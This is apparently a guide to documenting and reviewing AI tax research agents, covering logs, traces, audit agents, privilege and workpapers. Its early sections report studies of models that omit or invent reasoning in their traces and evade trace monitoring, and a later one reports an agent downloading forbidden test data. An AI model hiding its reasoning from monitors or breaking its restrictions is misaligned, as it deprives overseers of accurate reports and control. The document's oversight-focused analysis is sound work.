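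A research agent could meet the same situation in a client's file. Suppose an email says that the previous adviser used 130%, and the agent adopts that rate. Its trace might mention only the statute, but the action log would at least show that the agent had read the email before it wrote the figure.

Later studies have produced very different rates. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested open-weight models and found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases, almost twice the share in the Anthropic study. The model still left hints unacknowledged in about one case in four. The paper discusses evidence that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. A tax firm therefore can't infer from a published percentage how often its own agent's traces are incomplete.

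The problem also arises without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justify it with different arguments. A tax model might answer "yes" when asked whether a cost falls before a start date and, in a separate run, "yes" when asked whether it falls after. Each trace could look sensible on its own. Models that reason at length before answering did better, but were still not entirely faithful.

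An agent's stated rationale can omit reasoning that appears in its trace. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found models that acknowledged a hint in the trace but left it out of the answer, sometimes inventing another justification. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted text into models' traces, such as a note to avoid mentioning Lincoln. The answers changed, which is evidence that traces affect what models write. When asked to explain those answers, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted reasoning 35.3% of the time if it was plausible, and Qwen3-8B, a small model, did so 14.2% of the time. When the inserted reasoning was extreme, the rates fell to 5.1% and 1.0%.

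Asking the agent afterwards why it chose a figure is unreliable because the model will write a new explanation. That explanation may be legally correct, but it is poor evidence of what happened in the earlier run.

More capable models may not produce more informative traces. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is, roughly, how well someone can detect a model's misbehaviour from its trace. Astra has more control over what its trace contains and is less likely to include incriminating information.

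These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, which a tax firm wouldn't do. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and says it shows the need for auditing methods that examine more than the trace. A firm whose review depends on reading traces should check that they are still useful each time it changes models.

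Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes a model that reportedly uses looped transformers. This design runs text through the same layers of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more computation without writing anything down. The experts in the article worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

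### When an imperfect trace still helps

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that traces can be highly informative even if they fail tests like Anthropic's. A model can follow a simple hint without writing about it, but in a task with many dependent steps it generally has to write down intermediate results to use them. OpenAI similarly suggests that, for Astra, the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

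If this argument is right, a trace will reveal little about where the model got the 86% rate, because recalling a number takes no written steps. It should be more useful for checking how the model decided which scheme applies, since the model has to find the start of the accounting period, compare it with the start of the scheme and then choose a rate. Suppose the agent calculates £12,000 and writes in its trace that most of the spending came after 1 April 2024. The reviewer can see from the trace, but not from the £12,000 alone, that the agent applied the wrong test, because the law bases the choice of scheme on when the accounting period began.

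If the reasoning trace contains an error, the reviewer can check that point against the statute, although the model may have corrected the error before answering. A trace with no visible error is much weaker evidence, because the model may have left out whatever misled it, so it shouldn't shorten the review. The trace is worth reading when an answer looks wrong, when reruns disagree, or when the conclusion depends on a long calculation.

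### Showing that nobody has changed the log

In a dispute, someone may claim that the firm altered its log after the event. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash is a code of the same kind as the checksums in the corpus record. The software calculates each entry's hash from the previous hash and the new entry together:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

Here H is the hash function, hₙ is the hash for entry n, and ‖ joins the two pieces of text.

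Suppose the log entries are the numbers 12, 40 and 7, and the software gives each one a code by multiplying the previous code by 31, adding the entry and keeping the last three digits. Starting from zero, the codes are 12, 412 and 779. If someone changes the first entry to 13, the codes become 13, 443 and 740, so a change at the beginning alters the code at the end. This simple formula would be easy to cheat, so real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

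An administrator with full access could still edit an entry and recalculate every later hash, so the firm needs to keep a copy of the latest hash where that administrator can't change it, such as on a system someone else runs or with an outside timestamping service. In the toy example, the altered log would end in 740, but the outside copy would still be 779. Entries made after the last outside copy are unprotected until the next one, which could take up to a day if the firm sends one hash each evening.

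Like a checksum, the chain does not show that an entry was true when it was written. It also can't reveal events the software never recorded, such as an adviser's question to a public chatbot on a phone.

### Using a second agent to read the log

A long run can produce more log entries than a reviewer has time to read. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific data analysis that gives the job of reading them to audit agents, which work outside the research itself. The system records every query, report and version of its code in a series of checkpoints, each of which preserves the state of the work at one moment. A scientist can ask the audit agents what evidence supports a claim, have them reproduce a result, or return the project to an earlier checkpoint.

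To test the audit agents, the researchers took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's work on classifying stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An auditor built on GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for the altered claims. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.965 when it had the research record and 0.268 when it had only the report.

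An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would have had 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 score of 0.667. The auditor without the record scored lower than that, so it must have missed most of the altered claims. The higher score of 0.965 is still impressive, because no such shortcut could reach it.

Auditors did less well with the records of two other research agents. In one case, a report gave a coverage figure as 58.7% when the true value was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they found only pointed to another file containing the true value. In another, a report no longer included the warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed this, because the evidence was spread across separate experiments. A tax log should therefore store the passage, its version and the draft sentence it supports in linked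 entries, so that nobody has to piece them together from several files.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight reviewers an hour to find errors that the researchers had inserted into a paper. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent, and found an average of 3.50. With four people in each group, the size of the difference is very uncertain. The study also can't separate the benefit of the audit agent from that of the checkpoints, because neither group had one without the other.

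Outside these tests, an audit agent found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data during a project despite being told not to. The team identified the round where this happened, returned to the checkpoint before it and resumed with stronger restrictions. A tax firm could similarly use an audit agent to look for searches outside the approved corpus, although simple software can catch the obvious cases more cheaply.

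The results may be less encouraging for errors of law. The claims the researchers altered contradicted evidence in the record, so the auditor could find them by comparing the two. If a tax agent never considers the exclusion for indirect activities, its log and draft will match, and both will be incomplete. Queen and colleagues note more generally that their scores measure how well auditors detect errors in a research record, not scientific correctness.

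Audit agents can also raise false alarms. In one session, an audit agent withdrew its claim of a numerical error after a reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper. A firm that uses an audit agent should let it read the log but not change it, and have a person check its findings.

### How long to keep the log

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Providers (Article 19) and organisations that use the systems (Article 26) must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. When these duties take effect, they probably won't apply to a private firm's ordinary tax research. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, but not advising private clients. A firm whose partner uses the agent while sitting as an arbitrator should take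 legal advice.

Six months would be too short for tax work in any case. HMRC generally has four years from the end of an accounting period to make an assessment on a company, six if the company or its adviser was careless and twenty if the error was deliberate. For the company's 2024 accounting year, the first two limits fall at the end of 2028 and 2030. The client may also have several years to sue the firm for negligence. A firm therefore has good reason to keep its own copy of the log for as long as the rest of the client file, because the provider may delete its copy much sooner.

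Data protection law limits how long the firm may keep personal data, but deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the link to the next one. One solution is to store the client's information separately and put only its hash in the chain, so the firm can delete the information and leave the chain intact. Someone could easily work out a short piece of information, such as a client's income, from its hash by trying every likely amount, so the software should add a long random value before calculating the hash and delete that value along with the information.

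The log may hold more about a client than the final advice does, including facts that turned out to be irrelevant. Access to it should follow the same rules as access to the client file, and technical staff who maintain the agent may need only times and error messages. In an ethics opinion cited in Morgan Lewis' *Using AI in Tax Workflows?* (2026), the New York City Bar tells lawyers to consider where an AI tool stores data, for how long, whether the supplier trains on it and whether the user can have it deleted. It also tells them to consider how someone might obtain the data through discovery, the US litigation process in which each side must hand over relevant documents.

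### Whether an opponent can obtain the log

Two protections in US law may let a party withhold a document from an opponent. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or provide legal advice. The work product doctrine covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation. In 2026, courts began to decide how both apply to exchanges with AI tools.

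In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026), a federal judge in New York, ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected about 31 documents recording a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude. The defendant had a lawyer but used Claude on his own initiative. The exchanges weren't privileged because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on users' exchanges and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Sending the documents to his lawyer afterwards didn't change that. They weren't work product because the lawyer had neither requested them nor shaped their content.

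Other courts have protected some AI material as work product. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight opinions on AI exchanges in about four months, including these:

| Case | Who used the AI tool | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Heppner* | Defendant with a lawyer, on his own initiative | No protection |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco* | Plaintiff representing herself | Protected as work product |
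| *Morgan v. V2X* | Plaintiff representing himself | Protected as work product, but he had to name the tool that received confidential information |
| *Tate Group v. Legacy* | A company's representative | Most chats protected, but the company had to list the discovery documents it had shared with ChatGPT |
| *Assini v. Hayward* | Defendant representing himself | Subpoena to OpenAI for his account materials blocked |
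| *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell* | Expert witness | Ordered to produce the prompts |

Part of the courts' disagreement is about whom the work product doctrine protects. Rakoff holds that it exists to protect a lawyer's thinking, so it doesn't cover a client's independent research. The federal civil rule covers material prepared "by or for" a party, and the law firm Morgan Lewis reads it as protecting a tax department's own preparation for litigation even if no lawyer directed the work. Jones Walker reports that in *Tate*, a Texas judge rejected the argument that the doctrine doesn't cover a non-lawyer's chats with an AI tool. He also followed *Warner* and *Morgan* in holding that disclosing material ends its protection only if the material reaches an opponent or the disclosure substantially raises the risk that it will.

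None of these decisions binds another court, and no appeals court had reviewed any of them at the time of Baker Donelson's survey. The order about the expert's prompts is on hold while the court considers an objection, according to Baker Botts' *Are Your Conversations With Claude Discoverable?* (2026).

The more favourable rulings are of limited help to a tax firm. Hernandez (2026) explains in *Protecting Privilege in the Age of AI* that work product protection rarely covers return preparation or tax planning, because this work is done before anyone expects litigation. Routine advice depends on attorney-client privilege or on section 7525 of the Internal Revenue Code, which gives similar but narrower protection to advice from accountants and other authorised tax practitioners. *Heppner* did not address section 7525, and Law360 reported that no tax case had yet examined the confidentiality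 of exchanges with AI, so it is unclear whether section 7525 would protect an agent's action log.

*Heppner* also involved a client using a consumer service alone, rather than an adviser using a firm's own agent under a confidentiality agreement. Rakoff accepted that Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had directed its use. He relied on *United States v. Kovel*, a 1961 case that extended privilege to an accountant helping a lawyer give legal advice. For a sensitive matter, the lawyer could engage the accounting firm in writing to provide that kind of help and direct the agent's use, with a separate log. An enterprise contract helps show that the exchanges were confidential, but Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026) warns that it doesn't create privilege by itself.

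The UK Supreme Court decided in *Prudential* (2013) that legal advice privilege does not cover tax advice from accountants. A separate statutory rule lets tax advisers withhold from HMRC some communications about their advice, but an internal log may not count as a communication. A UK accounting firm should assume that a court could order it to disclose its logs.

A firm that kept no log would lose its best evidence of careful work, and the provider might still have its own record. Gunderson Dettmer notes that prompts and outputs may be records that a company has to preserve. The firm should set retention periods in advance, including one for reasoning traces, and suspend automatic deletion as soon as it expects a dispute. Traces need particular thought because they can contain abandoned arguments that an opponent might present as the firm's own doubts, and deleting them on a fixed schedule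 is easier to defend than deleting them after a client complains.

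## Recording assumptions and risks in a workpaper

Few reviewers would have time to reconstruct the agent's answer from the action log. The shortened sample log for the £80,000 of cloud costs has 11 entries, and a full log with every passage and failed search could have hundreds. The workpaper has to summarise in a page or two what the agent concluded and what that conclusion depends on.

A practical way to list the assumptions is to start at the conclusion and work backwards. The saving of £17,200 depends on the cost, the share of it that served research and development (R&D), the rate of relief, and the company's size, accounting period and tax rate. Each of these needs an authority or a piece of evidence, with the number of the log entry where the agent found it. The workpaper should list anything that has neither as an assumption.

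Most searches that found nothing useful can stay in the log. But if the conclusion depends on something not existing, such as an exception to the relief, the workpaper should cite the searches that failed to find it. It should also mention any material the agent saw that contradicts the conclusion, and explain why the agent didn't follow it.

The surrounding software can fill in the run number, versions and citations from its own records. The agent should record each assumption in a separate field when it makes it. If it waits until the end, it may write a neater account that doesn't match the assumptions it made during the run.

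### The audit test and what tax standards ask

Auditors already have a test for whether a file is good enough. Under ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand from the file the work done, the evidence obtained, the significant matters that arose, and the conclusions and main judgements. AS 1215, the documentation standard for audits of US public companies, sets almost the same test and adds that this reader must be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when.

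Under both standards, an auditor can explain or clarify the file in conversation, but the conversation can't replace written support. Both also require auditors to document information that contradicts their conclusion on a significant matter.

The imagined reader knows auditing and the client's industry, so the preparer doesn't have to explain either in the file. The tax equivalent would be a corporation tax specialist who has never met the client. They know what R&D relief is, but not how the company worked out that all £80,000 was for R&D, so the file needs to include that.

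Tax research has no identical rule. In the UK, the PCRT Group tells members to keep timely notes of the reasons for their judgements when they apply its tax planning standards. It expects members to be able to identify, support and, where appropriate, defend those judgements, and considers notes made at the time the most convincing evidence. It does not want paperwork for its own sake. This guidance concerns tax planning, but Tax Adviser argues that the principle of appropriate documentation covers all tax services.

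In the US, Circular 230 regulates the quality of written advice but doesn't prescribe a form of workpaper. Section 10.37, as quoted in Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI*, requires assumptions to be reasonable, including those about future events. A record of where an assumption came from makes it much easier for a practitioner to show that it was reasonable.

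A tax firm can adopt the audit test voluntarily by giving a finished workpaper to a specialist from another team and asking what the conclusion depends on. The workpaper fails the test if the specialist has to call the preparer to answer.

### The Financial Reporting Council's documentation guidance

In *AI in audit* (June 2025), the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), says firms should document AI tools partly in their central files and partly in the file for each audit. The table summarises the split for tools that perform audit procedures.

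| Topic | The firm records centrally | The engagement team records on the audit file |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the tool does, its objective and the type of technology | A brief description, the objective and the version used |
| Suitability | The criteria for using it | How this engagement met them, and how the team made sure that the input data were complete and accurate |
| Reliability | Development history, governance, tests and approved versions | Evidence of central approval, unless the approval covers every engagement |
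| Use | Training and guidance, including how to reduce automation bias | Changes to the settings, the data and prompts entered, and how the team used the output |

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output even when other evidence casts doubt on it.

The FRC expects firms to keep more of a tool's documentation centrally when more engagements use the tool. A bespoke tool needs more documentation on the audit file. Other tools, such as a chatbot that answers staff questions about the firm's methods, may not need an entry on the file if an experienced auditor could understand the audit without one.

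In an FRC example that closely resembles the use of a tax research agent, a team uses a language model to research the client's business environment and checks every output against the cited source. The FRC accepts that the team may then document less about the tool, because the checking makes it less relevant that AI found the material. Similarly, once a tax reviewer has read the 86% rate in section 1044, a description of the model adds little. But reading the cited sources can't reveal an exception that the agent never looked for, so a tax firm should still keep a record of the searches.

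If a team has run a tool several times, the FRC lets the team judge whether to document the key points of every run or only the last. A tax firm should record any run that gave a different answer, because the reviewer needs to know the results varied.

The FRC's worked example also shows how to follow up a false input. An AI tool flags accounting entries whose values look unusual for their descriptions, but the audit team finds that the values are correct. The unflagged entries with the same description may therefore be the riskier ones. The team investigates those too and finds that the transactions are genuine but wrongly described. It then records why it believes the error doesn't extend any further. A tax adviser who discovers that the agent used the wrong accounting period should likewise check what else in the file depended on that period.

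The guidance isn't prescriptive, and the FRC says it will assess firms only against the auditing and quality management standards. The FRC also warns that excessive documentation can take time away from work that would improve the audit more.

### The 2026 guidance on generative and agentic AI

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) is for the central teams that build AI tools for auditors. It divides the risks to audit quality into three categories. A tax firm faces much the same risks.

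| Risk | What goes wrong | Possible tax equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient output | The tool invents, omits or distorts information, reasons badly or contradicts itself | The draft uses the old rate of 130% |
| Misuse of output | The output is sound, but someone reads too much into it | The adviser treats a note on cloud costs as a review of the whole R&D claim |
| Non-compliant methodology | The firm's method permits a use that falls short of the standards | The firm's procedures let staff send advice without reading the authorities |

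According to the guidance, deficient output is partly due to what people give the tool. In one example, an auditor uploads last year's memo, which contains some outdated facts, and the final output misses important points.

The FRC groups its remedies for deficient output into four kinds: system design and development; certification (evaluating and testing a tool for a particular use); staff education and governance; and human review and oversight. Doing more of one may justify doing less of another. For instance, a lighter review may be enough if a tool does well in testing and staff know how to use it. Two invented examples show how the balance can shift.

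In the first example, a tool summarises a company's board minutes so that the auditor can focus on the most relevant parts. It divides the minutes into labelled sections, summarises each meeting, identifies themes across meetings and combines the results, citing the section behind each point. The auditor must still read the minutes, so the firm can tolerate more errors in testing than it otherwise could. The audit file records that the team used the tool to focus its review, how the output affected further work, and what the team concluded from the minutes.

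The second example is a tool that selects contracts for revenue testing. It extracts features that suggest risk, such as bonuses and refunds, evaluates those that need judgement, and calculates a score for each contract. Contracts above a threshold become the sample. Nobody checks the classification contract by contract, so the firm relies much more on its earlier tests of the tool. The team documents:

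- its use of an AI tool to choose the sample
- its assessment that the engagement met the criteria for using the tool
- the contracts selected and the risk indicators in each
- the testing it then performed

In both examples, the firm keeps the rest of the tool's documentation centrally.

When the reviewer reads every provision a tax research agent cites, the work resembles the board minutes. But the agent also decides which exceptions to mention, and usually nobody reads the ones it leaves out, so that part of the work is closer to the contract sample and needs heavier testing.

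The FRC suggests showing staff an explanation of an output so that they do not misinterpret it, which could include the chain of thought that led to it. However, a model's chain of thought can omit what influenced the answer, so a reviewer might take it for a fuller explanation than it is. It is safer to put the stated rationale and the authorities in the workpaper and leave the chain of thought in the log.

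### How the profession received it

In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), practitioners welcome the guidance's risk categories and examples but find gaps. Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board, thinks misuse of output is the hardest risk to deal with, because staff need training in judgement and scepticism as well as in the software. He was disappointed to find automation bias "buried in just a single paragraph". The guidance mentions it in several places, including the passages on review and oversight, but never at length, so his complaint is largely fair.

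Clark also wanted advice on dealing with suppliers, because most AI in auditing comes as a new feature in a product the firm already uses. Ian Pay, the institute's head of data analytics and technology, points out that smaller firms lack the specialist teams the guidance assumes and depend heavily on outside suppliers. A small tax practice would face the same difficulty with the central records, and may have to ask its supplier for test results the supplier doesn't want to share.

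Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the accounting firm RSM UK, who was in the working group that contributed to the guidance, says some readers found it dense. He advises auditors considering it to focus on the two examples.

Its legal weight is modest for now. But in ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit*, two lawyers from Kingsley Napley recommend that firms make alignment with it a compliance priority, noting that the FRC calls it a "conceptual foundation for future FRC work in this area".

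### Four kinds of assumption

It helps to sort assumptions by kind because a different person can usually confirm each one.

**Facts supplied by the client.** The finance director stated by email that all £80,000 went on R&D. The agent can't test this statement, so the workpaper should attribute it to the email. Client facts may also come from AI-generated records. ICAEW's *Topical guidance covering the application of PCRT to the ethical use* (2026) describes firms that use AI-generated minutes of client meetings for the factual part of an advice note, and tells members to check those minutes for completeness and accuracy. Recording the source as "automatic transcript of call, not yet checked" gives the reviewer much more information than recording it as "client".

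Some assumptions are facts the agent has inferred. For example, it might read in the accounts that the company has 40 staff and conclude that the company is small. This may be wrong, because the size test can also count the staff and turnover of connected companies. A 40-person subsidiary of a large group would fail the test. Inferred facts need the most care because the client doesn't know the agent has assumed them and so can't correct them.

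**Readings of unclear law.** When a provision can reasonably be read in more than one way, the agent has to choose a reading and record that it made a choice. The PCRT Group requires members to tell clients about material uncertainty in the law, even if the tax authority is unlikely to intervene. Members should also tell the client what view the authority could reasonably be expected to take if it knew all the facts, or that its view is unknown. The entry therefore needs HMRC's reading as well as the agent's.

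**Scope limits.** The agent may have researched the cloud costs without considering whether the company's projects count as R&D. That omission could be proper, but someone who sees only the £17,200 figure may think the whole claim has been reviewed.

Each entry also needs its source, its effect on the conclusion if false, and the person who must confirm it. The source should be specific enough for the reviewer to open. The effect should be an amount of money wherever possible, since "this could affect the relief" doesn't help anyone decide what to check first. The PCRT Group similarly suggests that advice should include the potential impact of a change in the assumptions. The person should be someone who knows the answer. A finance director can confirm what the company paid for hosting, but the head of engineering is more likely to know what the servers were used for.

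Members may rely on reasonable assumptions, but not on ones they know to be unrealistic. If the £80,000 is the company's entire hosting bill and the same supplier also hosts its live product, the adviser cannot reasonably assume that the whole amount was for R&D, even if the email supports that assumption.

### Whether models notice missing facts

An agent can list an assumption only if it notices that a fact is missing, and published tests suggest that it may not. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that lacked one necessary fact and asked them to choose, from a list, the question that would supply it. The models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40% to 50% of the time on logic and planning problems. They often chose wrongly even on problems they could solve when given all the facts.

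*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should have declined to answer, including some that left out information. Further training in reasoning, which usually improves answers, made models 24% worse on average at abstaining. A carefully written instruction helped but didn't solve the problem.

Both tests used short questions and models that their suppliers have since replaced, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current tax agent would miss a fact. But they show why a firm shouldn't depend on the agent to notice. For reliefs the firm handles often, a specialist can list the conditions in advance. For this relief, the list would include the accounting period, company size, tax rate, use of the servers, any subsidy and any notice to HMRC. The software requires either a fact and its source or the entry "not known" for each condition,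 and sends the adviser a question for each one marked "not known".

A list made for one relief won't help with an unusual question. The agent can instead draw up its own list from the provisions it has opened, and the reviewer should check that list with the rest of the work. The software should also make the agent ask for missing facts before it calculates, because the request can look like a formality once the draft contains a figure such as £17,200.

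### Stating the risk of a conclusion

"Low risk" could mean that the law is clear, that the amount is small or that the client is unlikely to face an inquiry. Circular 230 bars advisers from considering the chance of an inquiry, so a workpaper should specify whether the rating refers to the law or the amount. It should also separate legal risk from factual risk. For the cloud costs, the statute fixes the 86% rate and leaves little room for argument, but the figure for the share used in R&D is based on one email.

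US tax practice uses ranked confidence levels for the legal part. Advisers often attach percentages to these levels, but the Treasury's regulations give a percentage only for "more likely than not".

| Level | Usual estimate of the chance of success | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | About 20% | Can protect the taxpayer from the penalty for a substantial understatement if the return discloses the position |
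| Substantial authority | About 40% | Gives the same protection without disclosure |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | What a paid preparer generally needs to believe about a tax shelter or certain reportable transactions |

The first two uses apply outside tax shelters. A reasonable basis is a relatively high standard despite the low percentage, and a merely possible argument doesn't meet it. Substantial authority depends on the authorities on both sides, so an agent can't establish it by counting the cases in the client's favour.

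Opinion letters often express higher levels of confidence, using "should" for a chance of roughly 70% or more and "will" for near certainty. In the sample log, J. Moss changed "will save" to "should save". A reader used to US opinion letters could take "should" as a formal confidence level, so a firm should define such words and use them only as defined.

A position that depends on several contested points can be less likely to succeed than any one of them. If three independent points each have an 80% chance of success, the chance of winning all three is about 51% (0.8³), so an agent that reports 80% confidence in the whole position could overstate its chances by almost 30 percentage points. If all three points depend on the same issue, the chance stays at 80%. The workpaper should therefore show a separate grade for each point and whether the points depend on the same issue.

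UK tax has no equivalent scale of confidence levels. Members must base tax planning on a realistic assessment of the facts and a credible view of the law. If a member believes that HMRC's reading is wrong, the PCRT Group requires the member to tell the client about the disagreement, the risks and the likely cost of resolving a dispute. A UK workpaper can record those points without giving a percentage.

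### Whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy

An agent's stated confidence is useful in a workpaper only if it tracks how often the agent is right. If a model is well calibrated, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Suppose an agent answers 100 test questions. It states 95% confidence for 60 of them and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It states 70% for the other 40 and gets 26 right, which is 65%. Expected calibration error, a common measure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

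0.6 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.65| = 0.11

The agent's stated confidence is therefore off by 11 percentage points on average. But a low error doesn't guarantee that the confidence figures are useful. This agent got 74 answers right overall, so stating 74% every time would have reduced its error to zero without showing the reviewer which answers to doubt.

Models tend to be overconfident. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that models asked to state their confidence as a percentage mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, as people do. More capable models did better but were still poorly calibrated. OpenAI's *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) found that models also overstated their confidence on short factual questions, although answers with higher stated confidence were more often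 right. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that models often couldn't predict when their answers about US court cases were false.

The OpenAI study also asked each question 100 times. For its best-calibrated model, o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched the chance that it was correct. Agreement between reruns may therefore be a better sign that an answer is correct than the agent's stated confidence. But reruns can't expose an error the agent makes every time, such as one caused by never finding the relevant exception.

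These studies tested models that are now old, and none covered the strength of a tax position, where nobody knows the right answer until a court decides. The workpaper shouldn't contain a percentage from the model until the firm has measured its own agent's calibration on similar questions. The agent can instead list the authorities for and against, HMRC's view, and the unconfirmed facts, and leave the reviewer to assign the level.

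Overconfidence also limits how far a firm can rely on an agent to refer questions to a person. In the FRC's contract example, the model refers a question when it is uncertain, so it won't refer one that it gets wrong with high confidence. The fictional firm in the example partly addresses this by testing whether the tool refers deliberately ambiguous contracts.

### A completed workpaper

This workpaper covers the year starting 1 January 2024. It uses the run in the sample log and some further invented details about the client.

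**Client file 3381: R&D relief on cloud costs**

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How much corporation tax does R&D relief save on £80,000 of cloud costs in the year to 31 December 2024? |
| Conclusion | £17,200 if the whole cost served R&D. Provisional until A1 to A6 are confirmed. The claim is due by 31 December 2026. |
| Facts | Invoices show £80,000 paid for hosting during the year. The company made a profit. |
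| Authorities | Corporation Tax Act 2009, section 1044(8) (86% rate) and section 1125 (cloud computing), in the versions for this accounting period; Appointed Day Regulations 2024 (start of the new scheme). Log entries 3, 6 and 9. |
| Analysis | The year began on or after 1 April 2023, so cloud costs can qualify, and before 1 April 2024, so the old scheme applies. £80,000 × 86% = £68,800; £68,800 × 25% = £17,200. |
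| Contrary material | HMRC's CFM95810 gives 130%. Not followed, because the statute sets 86% for this expenditure. Log entry 2. |
| Legal risk | Low on the rate and dates; moderate on A4. |
| Factual risk | High until A1 is confirmed. If the company claims £17,200 and the true share is 50%, it must repay £8,600 with interest. A penalty for carelessness could add up to £2,580. |
| Record | Run of 17 September 2026; research prompt 14; corpus of 15 September 2026; model version in the log. |
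| Preparation and review | Drafted by the agent and edited by J. Moss, 17 September 2026. Reviewer and date: open. |

| No. | Kind | Assumption | Source | Result if false | Who confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Client fact | All £80,000 served R&D | Finance director's email | £12,040 at 70%; £8,600 at 50% | Head of engineering, with usage records |
| A2 | Agent's inference | The company counts as small or medium-sized | 40 staff in the accounts; section 1119 not opened | £12,000, under the credit for larger companies | J. Moss, from the group's accounts |
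| A3 | Agent's inference | The 25% tax rate applies to the whole deduction | Last year's tax calculation | £13,072 if the rate is 19% | J. Moss |
| A4 | Unclear law | £10,000 of hosting for test copies of the product counts as R&D use | Government R&D guidelines; no case found; HMRC's view unknown | £15,050 | R&D tax specialist |
| A5 | Client fact | The company gave HMRC any advance notice due by 30 June 2025 | Finance director's email | Nil | J. Moss, from HMRC's acknowledgement |
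| A6 | Scope limit | The projects are R&D and meet the other conditions; not researched | Adviser's instructions | Nil if the projects are not R&D | R&D tax specialist |

A1 matters most among the doubtful facts because the relief is proportional to it. If *s* is the share of the cost that served R&D, the saving is:

£80,000 × *s* × 86% × 25% = £17,200 × *s*

Each percentage point therefore changes the saving by £172. At 70%, the saving falls to £12,040, and at 50% to £8,600. The invoices don't show how the servers were used, so they can't establish the R&D share. Better evidence would be the hosting supplier's usage records by project, together with an engineer's explanation of which projects were R&D. If those records show that £56,000 of the cost was for R&D servers, the adviser changes A1 to a confirmed fact at 70%, attaches the records and amends the conclusion to £12,040. The earlier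 version stays on file with its date so later readers can see why the figure changed.

Each result in the table applies when only one entry is false. If the share is 70% and the company is also too large for this relief, the saving is £8,400, which is not in the table. Listing every combination would make the page hard to read, but the software can recalculate the saving when the reviewer changes more than one entry.

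For A2, the workpaper records that the agent never opened section 1119, rather than citing the section as if the agent had applied it. A better agent would have opened the section and asked about the group.

### Common failures

Many drafts end with caveats that would be equally true in any file, such as a warning that the law may change or that the reader should consult a professional, even though a workpaper's reader is one. The firm can delete any caveat that would fit another client's file unchanged, or replace it with the particular fact that is in doubt. For example, A1 would replace "The result depends on the accuracy of the information provided". Very long lists, like stock caveats, can obscure the important assumptions. If an agent records 40 assumptions, including that the company exists and that the invoices are in pounds, the reviewer may miss the one worth £8,600.

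Assumptions can also go unnoticed in a draft's prose. The sentence "As a small company, the client can deduct an extra 86%" looks like a statement of law, but it depends on the client being a small company, which the agent never checked. Software can catch some of these assumptions by searching for phrases such as "as a", "since the company" and "given that". A second model can list the facts the draft relies on and compare them with the facts and assumptions recorded in the workpaper, though it may miss some too.

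Leaving out contrary authority is harder to detect because the draft reads better without it. A draft that omitted HMRC's 130% figure would be shorter and still correct, but a reviewer who later came across CFM95810 wouldn't know whether the agent had considered it. Omitting a court decision is worse, since the client may go ahead without knowing that a judge has rejected the argument. The software can compare the log with the workpaper, list every document the agent received but didn't mention, and require a reason for each one that deals with the same provision. This won't find an adverse case that the search never returned, so the agent should also run at least one search for authority against its conclusion and record the result even if it finds nothing.

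## Testing the agent before relying on it

A firm can measure how often the agent's conclusions are wrong by giving the agent questions whose answers the firm already knows. A workpaper can't show this because it covers only what one conclusion depends on. Published benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) can help a firm choose a model, but they don't include the firm's corpus and rarely cover its type of work.

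### Building the test set

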